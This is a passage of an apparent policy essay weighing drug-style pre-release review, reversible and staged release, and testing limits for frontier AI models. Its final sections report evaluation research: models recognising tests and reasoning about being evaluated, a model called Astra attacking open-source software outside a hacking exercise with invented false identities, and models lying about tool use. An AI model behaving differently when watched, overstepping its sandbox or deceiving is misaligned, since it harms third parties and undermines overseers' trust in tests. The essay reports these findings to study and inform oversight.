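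Some problems with reviewing AI models before release may be harder to fix than others. In *An FDA for AI?*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell conclude that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. A pill has a fixed composition, whereas developers keep updating an AI model and other companies build on it, so it is hard to say where one product ends and another begins. Drug reviewers also know roughly which organs a toxic drug might damage, but experts disagree even about what kinds of harm AI could cause. Both problems make it harder to specify tests in advance, but they do not make monitoring easier, since people watching a released model also need some idea of what to look for.

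### The cost of delay

The main objection to requiring safety review before release is that delay can also kill people. A reviewer can err by approving a harmful product or by withholding a good one. The victims of a harmful drug are often identifiable, like the children who drank Elixir Sulfanilamide. People who die because a useful drug is late rarely know that it could have saved them, so reviewers face more pressure to avoid bad approvals than bad refusals.

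A simple calculation shows how the errors trade off. Suppose a product has a probability *p* of being harmful. If it is harmful, releasing it does damage *H*, and if it is safe, releasing it brings benefit *B*. Releasing it is better than withholding it when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*

If the possible damage equals the possible benefit, release is worthwhile whenever the product is more likely to be safe than harmful. If the damage would be 99 times as large, release is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 1%. A strict burden of proof therefore makes sense when the harm could greatly exceed the benefit, but is wasteful otherwise. More testing can reduce the risk of both releasing a harmful product and rejecting a good one, but people lose the benefits of a good product while they wait.

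The best-known attempt to measure this cost is *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman. He used data from before the 1962 amendments to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without them. The actual number fell by more than half after the amendments, and Peltzman attributed the drop to the law. He estimated that the value of the lost drugs far exceeded the savings from keeping ineffective ones off the market, leaving consumers with a net cost equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

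Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much of the decline in new drugs. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Companies in both countries were getting fewer new drugs from their research spending, so US law cannot explain the whole decline. But the fall was much steeper in the United States, which suggests that the amendments caused a substantial part of it. Patients also waited longer for the drugs that did arrive. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found in 1973 that many had reached Britain first, and this delay became known as the drug lag.

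Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which made reviews much faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on extremely pessimistic assumptions, drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of about 56,000 years. Before the law, the FDA had evidently been too slow, and people had died as a result.

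The right standard also varies with the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one for different illnesses. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated that regulators should accept a roughly 25% chance that a trial makes a useless drug look effective, instead of the usual 2.5%.

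The White House has argued against requiring AI models to pass a safety review before release because of the delay it would cause. "There will not be an FDA for AI," its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times on 3 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Krishnan argued that a central licensing agency would slow progress because developers would need "a team of lawyers" for each release. Yet weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and had held up the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Developers therefore faced delays even without a standing requirement, and they had no published standard they could meet to avoid them.

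### How defenders of gates reply

Much of the evidence on drug delay concerns how review before release works, not whether to require it. Peltzman studied the requirement to prove effectiveness, which Congress added 24 years after the requirement to prove safety. We can learn little from his results about a review that covers safety alone, which is what most proposals for AI involve. The gains after 1992 came mainly from hiring more reviewers to examine the same kind of evidence, so the FDA saved lives by speeding up its review while keeping it in place.

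Rushing a safety review to meet a deadline carries risks. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely than others to need serious new warnings or to leave the market for safety reasons. The FDA disputed some of the data.

Requiring review before release also produces evidence that would not otherwise exist. Companies run large drug trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, considers this one of the main lessons of drug regulation. Its *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024) argues that AI needs the same pressure, because outsiders know so little about how companies develop and deploy models. The institute calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor, though, and prefers to apply particular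 drug-style requirements where they fit. It also wants evidence of benefits. That would make review slower, but without such evidence nobody can say how much benefit is lost when a release is delayed.

Delaying a new AI model often does less harm than it first appears, because the developer's customers usually still have the previous model and lose only the improvement. The same is true of a drug that is slightly better than an existing treatment. The loss is greater when a model can do something valuable that no earlier one could, but developers also have the least experience with such models.

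Safety review before release can also require less evidence when more is already known about a product. For drugs, the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that testing and approval will increasingly limit how fast treatments reach patients as AI speeds up the discovery of promising molecules. It calls for faster approval where the science allows, without making approval less demanding where safety depends on it. Its example is biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological medicines, so regulators can draw on experience with the original. An AI developer could likewise submit less evidence for a minor update than for a model with new abilities, provided it could show that the update was minor.

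Defenders of review before release have a weaker answer to the complaint that it preserves bad tests. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that Congress adopted animal testing in haste in 1938, and that drug development remained tied to it even though animal tests often predict human reactions poorly. AI evaluations go out of date far faster than animal tests, so a law that listed specific evaluations could soon require developers to pass tests that no longer measured the danger. Lawmakers could instead specify what developers must demonstrate and let the tests change, but developers would then have more room to choose tests their models would pass.

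The case for a gate is also stronger when a product can do more damage before somebody stops it. A developer that can detect a problem and switch the model off within hours may greatly reduce *H*, and therefore the amount of proof worth waiting for, although monitoring does not change the probability that the model is harmful when it is released.

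## The case for deciding by whether a release can be reversed

A third view is that the right approach depends on whether a release can be undone. If a developer can withdraw a product as soon as it proves harmful, an early release may do little harm and let the developer learn a lot, but if nobody can withdraw it, that knowledge may come too late to use. Economists have modeled this idea mathematically and found that other factors matter too.

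### Gans's two-period model

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) is partly a reply to it. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that a pause helps only if people learn about the dangers while they wait. Some harms may appear only when people use the technology.

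Gans imagines a planner who wants the best outcome for society and decides how widely to release a product in each of two periods. The model has five quantities:

- *b* is the benefit of a full-scale release for one period.
- *d* is the damage a full-scale release does in one period if the product is harmful. It is larger than *b*, so nobody would knowingly release a harmful product.
- *p* is the probability, judged beforehand, that the product is harmful.
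- *k* is the weight the planner gives to the second period compared with the first. It lies between 0 and 1.
- *x* is the scale of the release in the first period, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody).

If the product is harmful, its use in the first period reveals this to the planner with probability *x*, the scale of the release. A full release (*x* = 1) always reveals the harm, and withholding the product (*x* = 0) reveals nothing. If no harm appears, the probability that the product is harmful falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *px*). For example, a half-scale release without visible harm lowers a probability of 25% to about 14%.

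Suppose that *b* = 1, *d* = 5 and *k* = 0.9. Without learning, the planner should release the product only if *b* is greater than *pd*, so *p* must be below 0.2.

### Reversible and irreversible releases

If the planner can withdraw the product, a full release in the first period has an expected value of *b* − *pd*. It also settles whether the product is harmful. In the second period the planner withdraws a harmful product and keeps a safe one, which is worth (1 − *p*)*b*. The total is

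*b* − *pd* + *k*(1 − *p*)*b*

This is positive when *p* is below (1 + *k*)*b*/(*d* + *kb*), or about 0.32 in the example. A planner who expects a net loss in the first period may still release the product, because the information is worth more than the expected loss. A partial release is never better than both a full release and no release, because each extra unit of scale adds at least as much value as the last.

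If the release is irreversible, whatever the planner releases in the first period stays in use in the second, even if it proves harmful. Suppose the planner expands to full scale if no harm appears. The expected value is then

(*x* + *k*)(*b* − *pd*) + *kp*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*)

The last term is the value of learning. The planner discovers a harm with probability *x*, but the discovery protects only the part of the market that does not yet have the product, which is 1 − *x*. A full release therefore teaches the planner everything at a point when nothing can be done about it. The best first step, as long as releasing is worthwhile at all and the result does not exceed 1, is

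*x* = ½ + (*b* − *pd*)/(2*kp*(*d* − *b*))

Immediate full release is best only when *p* is below *b*/((1 + *k*)*d* − *kb*), or about 0.12. Between that and about 0.23, the planner should hold some of the release back, and above 0.23 the planner should not release at all. The table compares the two cases, with value in units of *b*.

| Probability of harm | Best first step if reversible | Expected value | Best first step if irreversible | Expected value |
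|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Full release | 1.31 | Full release | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | Full release | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | Full release | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | Full release | 0.43 | None | 0 |
| 0.35 | None | 0 | None | 0 |

At a 25% chance of harm, a full release is worthwhile if the planner can undo it, but no irreversible release is worthwhile at any scale. At 10%, the planner should release the product at once whether or not the release can be reversed, and at 35% the planner should hold it back in both cases. Reversibility therefore changes the decision only in a middle range of risk, although it makes any worthwhile release more valuable.

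These figures come from the payoff formulas because some fractions printed in the January 2024 manuscript do not follow from them. The printed cut-off for a reversible release would be 0.46 in this example, but a full release loses almost half a unit on average at a probability of 0.4. The printed limit for an irreversible release would be 0.27 instead of 0.23. The corrections do not change the main conclusions. The journal version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), again concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly when adoption may be reversible.

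### When tests or time can reveal the harm

Gans contrasts learning from use with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover a harm without releasing the product. This is what a gate relies on. Suppose that tests lasting one period would find the harm, if it exists, with probability *q*. If the planner waits for the results and releases the product only if the tests find nothing, the expected value is

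*k*(*b* − *pd* + *pq*(*d* − *b*))

If the chance of harm is 25%, waiting for test results is better than releasing a product the developer could later withdraw, provided the tests would catch the harm at least 72% of the time. At 15%, a reversible release is better than waiting even for a perfect test, because the planner already expects the product to do more good than harm and would lose a period of benefits by waiting. For an irreversible release at the same 15% risk, tests are worth waiting for if they would catch the harm at least about 54% of the time.

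The quality of the tests therefore matters as much as whether the release can be reversed. Gans gives medicines as an example of products that developers can usefully screen in advance, because trial conditions resemble later use. He is less hopeful about screening when harm depends on how people change their behaviour. A school can test whether an AI tutor gives correct answers, but a short trial may not show whether pupils lose motivation over several years.

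Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarizes the argument for general readers, goes further and concludes that if people cannot learn during a pause, they have no option but to push forward unless they are "really worried". But that exception is broad, because in the example a planner should refuse even a reversible release once the chance of harm passes 32%, whether or not a test exists.

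Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion from a different assumption about learning. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. People learn only by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors have adopted the technology.

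Using the technology teaches nothing extra, so there is no reason to adopt it early to learn. The best course is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, there is a 20% chance of disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it. If the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, full adoption should then take about 40 years.

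If the technology raises growth by 1.8 points, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because the technology would do more damage in a disaster. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them. If the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, however, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

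These timescales are of little use for deciding how long to delay a particular AI model, because they depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster would take decades to appear. If it would appear after one year on average, the same formula gives full adoption in about seven years in the 0.6-point case. The authors defend their view of learning by pointing out that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also accept that early adoption might help people learn, but leave that for later work.

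### A limit on how fast a release may grow

With most products, some problems emerge as more people use them, and others emerge only with time. If a drug takes ten years to cause cancer, no one will find out in the first year, however many patients take it. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, model both kinds of learning together. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Scaling up faster reveals more and brings the benefits sooner, but it commits society to a larger scale and leaves less room to stop.

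The company may also know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society would like, for example because it might keep an outsized share of the gains or bear only part of the harm. The authors look for the rule that would best protect society in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however far its interests differ from society's.

They propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it controlled the company, given what it knows so far. The company may then choose any scale up to that limit without penalty. The limit never falls below the scale already reached, but how fast it rises depends on what people learn from use and from the passage of time.

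The limit stops a company with no private information from going further than the regulator would. A company with private information may choose to go slower, perhaps because it has seen bad news or wants to wait for more information. The regulator can welcome this, because a company that likes risk more than society does would hold back only when that was good for society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only such rule the regulator would still want to follow later. If the regulator would later want to abandon the rule, a company might press ahead in the hope that it would relent.

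The speed limit falls between a single review before release and monitoring alone. The regulator does not need proof of safety before the first small release, but must approve each expansion, partly on evidence from monitoring. The proof does not establish what the limit should be for any actual product, and the authors leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. Someone would also have to decide how to measure an AI model's scale. The number of users is one possibility, but a model that works unsupervised for days may be riskier with a thousand users than a chatbot with a million.

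Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a process closer to a drug trial, in which a regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited experiment, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. They favour this over taxing developers for the harm they cause, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs.

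### Missed harms and ignored warnings

Gans's example makes monitoring look better than it is likely to be. A full release always reveals the harm within one period, and the planner always acts on it. Suppose instead that there is only a probability *s* that somebody notices the harm and stops the product in time for the second period. The cut-off for a full reversible release becomes

(1 + *k*)*b*/((1 + *k*)*d* − *ks*(*d* − *b*))

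With *s* = 1 this is 0.32, as before. With *s* = 0.5 it falls to 0.25. With *s* = 0 it is 0.2, the same as with no learning, so a product that its developer could withdraw but never would is no better than an irreversible one.

A harmful release is reversed only if monitors notice the harm and the company acts on their warning. If monitors would catch a harm 80% of the time and the company would act on 60% of their warnings, *s* is only 0.48. A release with a 25% chance of harm is then no longer worthwhile, because it needs an *s* of at least 0.53. Vioxx could in principle have been withdrawn at any time, but it stayed on sale for years after a trial had pointed to its risks. Gans leaves out false alarms, which would add the losses from withdrawing safe products.

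In other respects the example is too pessimistic about monitoring. It assumes that the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to the size of the release, but a small release can be enough to reveal a common problem. If a product harms one user in a thousand, giving it to 1% of ten million people would harm about 100 of them. Adding more users would then do more damage than it would add knowledge, which favours starting small even when the release is reversible. Gans (2024) himself recommends small experiments in a commentary for general readers, along with reforms that make AI adoption easier to reverse. Detecting rare harms, or harms that arise only when a whole society uses a product, still requires a larger release.

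The cut-off also depends on the number of periods. If a safe product would stay useful indefinitely, the harm from a bad first period is small compared with the benefit of finding out whether the product is safe, and the cut-off for a reversible release in the example rises from 0.32 to about 0.71. Because the exact figures change so much with this assumption, they are poor guides to policy, and it is safer to rely on the direction in which each quantity moves the answer.

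Reversibility does little to justify risking a catastrophe. If the possible damage were 100 times the benefit, the two-period cut-off would be just under 2%, compared with 1% when the planner learns nothing. Withdrawing the product prevents damage in the second period but doesn't undo damage from the first, and *d* has to include any irreversible harm. Learning doesn't help if the disaster would end the second period altogether.

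Gans's planner also counts everyone's losses, whereas a developer may count mainly its own. If the developer in the example bore only two of the five units of damage, its cut-off would be 0.66, about twice the right one for society. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies tend to adopt the new technology too early because part of the damage falls on others. A company can therefore reason correctly about reversibility and still release a product it should have held back.

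### Staged release and early access for defenders

Staged release applies the main lesson of these models, and it works best if developers keep the early stages reversible. Publishing open weights is the clearest irreversible release, so a developer that plans to do so can offer a hosted model first and publish the weights only if no serious harm appears. But seeing no harm is weaker evidence of safety when monitoring misses more of it. If monitors would have caught a harm half of the time, seeing none lowers a 25% chance of harm to about 14%. In Gans's example, that is still too high for an immediate full release that nobody can undo.

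Developers can also choose who gets a product first. Gans treats all users alike, but people who find software flaws in order to fix them would gain a lot from a model that is good at hacking and are unlikely to misuse it. Early access also lets them repair flaws before attackers get the same model, which reduces the damage attackers can do. This reason for staging a release would apply even if the developer already knew everything about the model's abilities.

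In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model this as a race. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code to exploit it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. The authors assume installation takes about nine weeks after shipping. A developer decides how long defenders should have a new AI model before attackers do. To estimate each step's weekly chance of success, the authors gave benchmark results to five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1.

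The estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations, show why equal access favours attackers. With Mythos, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to find and exploit a single flaw, while a defender needs about ten weeks to ship a repair. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs almost twelve weeks. Giving defenders early access therefore lets the average defender ship a repair before the average attacker can exploit the flaw, although many people will not have installed the repair by then.

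If attackers and defenders always get new models at the same time, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos makes attacks about a quarter more frequent and barely reduces defenders' losses. In the main calculation, the best head start to give defenders with Mythos is 24 weeks, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release would. With one flaw to repair instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks.

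The case for some head start is stronger than the case for any particular length. When the authors varied the estimated abilities, a head start was best in 80–95% of simulations for each new model. But they had no data on what delay costs a developer, so they chose a value that made the length of the head start a real trade-off. They also assumed that attackers could not steal the new model or use a competitor's during the head start. If a rival released a similar model after a month, most of the advantage would disappear.

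Anthropic's release followed a similar pattern. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. According to Quartz (2026), the company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations had received the preview by June. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6, according to Landolt and colleagues.

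The public got a model of the same class after about nine weeks, far sooner than the 24 weeks in the calculation, but without all of the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says both names refer to the same underlying model. In the public version, Fable 5, safeguards pass questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously, knowing they would block some harmless requests, and said they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

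Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again describes one model with two levels of safeguards, and in late November the company opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector. Defenders can therefore keep their head start well after the public launch, but only while the safeguards work. An attacker who got around them would have much the same abilities as the defenders.

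The Firefox repairs are good evidence that defenders can use early access. We can't tell how many attacks that access prevented, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with the model in April. A developer also learns little from a trial among trusted defenders about how criminals would use the model, and still needs tests or a cautious public stage to find out.

Early access does not replace review before release either. Landolt and colleagues consider only models that have already met their developer's standard for release but have abilities that could help both sides. Anthropic first withheld its model from the public and widened access later. It had not published the weights, so it could comply when the US government forced it to withdraw the latest version of Mythos in mid-2026.

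### Adaptive licensing of drugs

The closest idea in medicine is adaptive licensing. A regulator first approves a drug for a small group of patients, usually those with a serious illness and few alternatives. The maker collects evidence from their treatment and from further trials, and the regulator then widens, narrows or withdraws the licence. The European Medicines Agency began piloting this approach in 2014 under the name "adaptive pathways".

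Adaptive licensing, unlike accelerated approval in the United States, includes a plan from the start to expand the group of patients as evidence grows. This makes it similar to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. The first licence is still a gate, because the maker must show that the drug is promising and reasonably safe for the first group.

Gans's formula helps explain why very ill patients should come first. If the benefit to them were 3 instead of 1 and the possible damage stayed at 5, the cut-off for a reversible release would rise from 0.32 to 0.74. A drug could therefore be worth giving to them but too risky for people with a mild form of the disease. Isakov and colleagues reason similarly in their calculation for pancreatic cancer.

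A drug regulator may struggle to keep the first group of users small, whereas the developer of a hosted AI model can choose who gets access. In many countries, doctors may prescribe an approved drug to patients outside the group named in its licence. If many do, more people will take the drug at first than the regulator intended, including the patients for whom the evidence is weakest.

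## What tests before release can and cannot find

In Gans's model, waiting for test results is worthwhile only if the tests are likely enough to find the harm. Their chance of finding it depends largely on how common it is. A trial with a few thousand patients will almost certainly reveal a common side effect but will probably miss a rare one, however carefully the researchers run it.

### The rule of three

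Suppose a drug harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it. The chance that *n* patients all escape the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate compatible with seeing no harm, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives the rule of three, which says that if an event does not occur in *n* cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*.

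If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The table shows what a trial of this size would probably find at different rates of harm, and how many people the drug would harm if ten million later took it.

| True rate of harm | Chance of at least one case among 3,000 patients | Expected cases among ten million users |
|---|---|---|
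| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 100 |

Real trials are usually less sensitive than this. According to the FDA, phase III trials typically have at most 3,000 patients, and some of them take a placebo or an older treatment. If only half take the new drug, a harm could occur in up to 1 in 500 patients even if the trial finds no cases.

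The rule also assumes that researchers would recognise a single case as a warning, which they could not do if the harm is also common without the drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial without the drug, and 1.1% would with it. With 1,500 patients in each group, researchers would expect 15 heart attacks in the group without the drug and 16 or 17 in the group taking it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 160,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If ten million people took the drug, it would cause 10,000 extra heart attacks.

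AI developers can run far more tests than a drug company can enrol patients, but people also use AI models far more often than they take any one drug. If 100,000 test conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in a billion real conversations. A developer would need three billion test conversations without a failure to be equally confident that a billion real ones would contain less than one failure on average.

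Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and explained in the prompt how inaccurate data would cause harm. OpenAI reported that Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs. Under the rule above, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700, and that limit applies only to this task under these conditions.

### Slow harms, untested groups and new uses

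No trial, however large, can detect harms that appear only after it ends. Phase III trials last one to four years, so they cannot detect a harm that takes twenty years to appear. Starting in the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties.

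Trials also often exclude pregnant women and patients with several illnesses, partly to protect them and partly because a more uniform group gives clearer results. A trial that finds no safety problems therefore gives little evidence about whether the drug is safe for the people it excluded. After approval, patients may combine drugs in ways that nobody tested. The antihistamine terfenadine was safe for most people, but it could cause dangerous heart rhythms in those who also took certain antibiotics or antifungal drugs, which stopped the body from breaking it down.

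Tests of AI models have similar gaps. Tests of single conversations will not show how a chatbot affects someone who talks to it every day for a year. OpenAI's tests on short tasks did not prepare the company for the long-running model it had to pause in 2026. Users also change what they do when a model improves. If a new model can work unsupervised for a day, people will give it jobs they never gave the old one, and the developer has no record of such jobs to test it on.

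### What reviewers missed in approved drugs

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) gives the best estimate of how much drug review misses. The study followed for a median of almost 12 years the 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one later safety event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) or a safety communication from the agency. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, longer than most phase III trials last.

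Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The rest were split almost evenly between boxed warnings and safety communications. FDA reviewers therefore rarely approved a drug that was later withdrawn for safety reasons, but they often approved one without knowing about a serious risk. The count includes only risks that somebody noticed after approval, so the true share of drugs approved with unknown risks was probably higher. But the FDA sometimes issues a warning on weak evidence, so some of the counted risks may not have been real.

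Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn's 2008 study of review deadlines suggests that reviewers could have found more of these risks with the evidence they had. The 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees also set deadlines for its reviews, and approvals began to cluster in the weeks before them. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning. Both estimates were very uncertain because there were few such events, and the range for withdrawals was 1.3 to 27.8.

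FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that corrected figures did not support the finding. The researchers revised their data and stood by their conclusion. Downing and colleagues later found a similar pattern, with nearly twice as many safety events among drugs approved close to a deadline, so the association probably does not come from errors in one dataset.

The cause may still be the drugs themselves rather than haste. Reviewers may take until the deadline over a drug because its risks are hard to judge, and such a drug would be more likely to cause safety problems later however long the review took. Downing and colleagues also found that drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others, possibly because those drugs were simpler cases.

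### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, whose chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial, an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Recent models are good at detecting this.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well a model can distinguish tests from real use. They showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The model labelled 99–100% of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, often revealed which records were tests.

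Models can spot tests when asked, but they think about being tested less often when nobody asks. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 for scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. In 27% of these tests, the model mentioned in its written reasoning that somebody might be evaluating its alignment, compared with about 0.02% of real conversations.

Training can make models more aware that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that showed this awareness in 2% of samples early in one training run and 20.6% late in the run. When Apollo Research tested Astra before its release, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples, against 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of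 misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. OpenAI states that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. But *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that when Apollo checked its own results with better methods, an apparent link between awareness and covert actions came from differences between the test settings. Within most settings, awareness and covert actions were not significantly correlated.

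Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software outside the exercise, for instance by inventing false identities to get malicious code accepted. These attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If the model attacked only targets it had correctly judged to be fake, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

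Running more tests does not solve this problem, because the rule of three applies only if test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, even a million more tests will only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A developer can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. An AI model's answers vary, so a question that produces a safe answer on the first attempt may produce a dangerous one on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger set of questions.

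Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* exceeds. The researchers assume that, for large *n*,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

They estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest questions in the test. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, −log *Q* shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −6 and −5, so the exponent has shrunk by one-sixth. Two more tenfold increases would shrink it by one-sixth each time, to about −3.5, so the worst question in 100,000 should have a chance of about 1 in 3,000. A test of 1,000 answers would very probably have contained no failures.

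Drug reviewers also treat milder injuries as evidence that a drug may cause more severe ones. If a few trial patients have jaundice and signs of liver damage in their blood, reviewers suspect that the drug will cause liver failure in a larger population, even if nobody in the trial had it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 questions for each and checked forecasts from small samples against the rest. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, and 72% did over a wider range of sample sizes. The method's forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence.

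Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular dangerous sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller, more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key term. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the worst question would produce that term in more than half of the answers. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions on whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, though those answers may not match what a model does when it acts freely.

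Risks that each look too small to worry about can also add up. If a million different questions each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is far more informative than a clean test result alone. Its main weakness is that both sets of questions came from the same source. Real attackers study a model and change their questions, and ordinary users find new purposes for it. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate the forecasts remain when this happens. They suggest continuing to forecast after release, using real questions instead of artificial ones, so that developers could estimate how much longer they could run the model at low risk.

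### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's method, which it has also called "production evals", is to take conversations that users had with an existing model, remove the last answer and have the new model write another. An automated grader checks the new answers for unwanted behaviour, and the rate it finds is the forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI can run the same grader on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the forecast was. OpenAI tried this before it released GPT-5.4, using conversations with GPT-5.2.

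Williams and colleagues evaluated replay on about 1.3 million de-identified conversations, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. For 13 cases in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, they compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical replay forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

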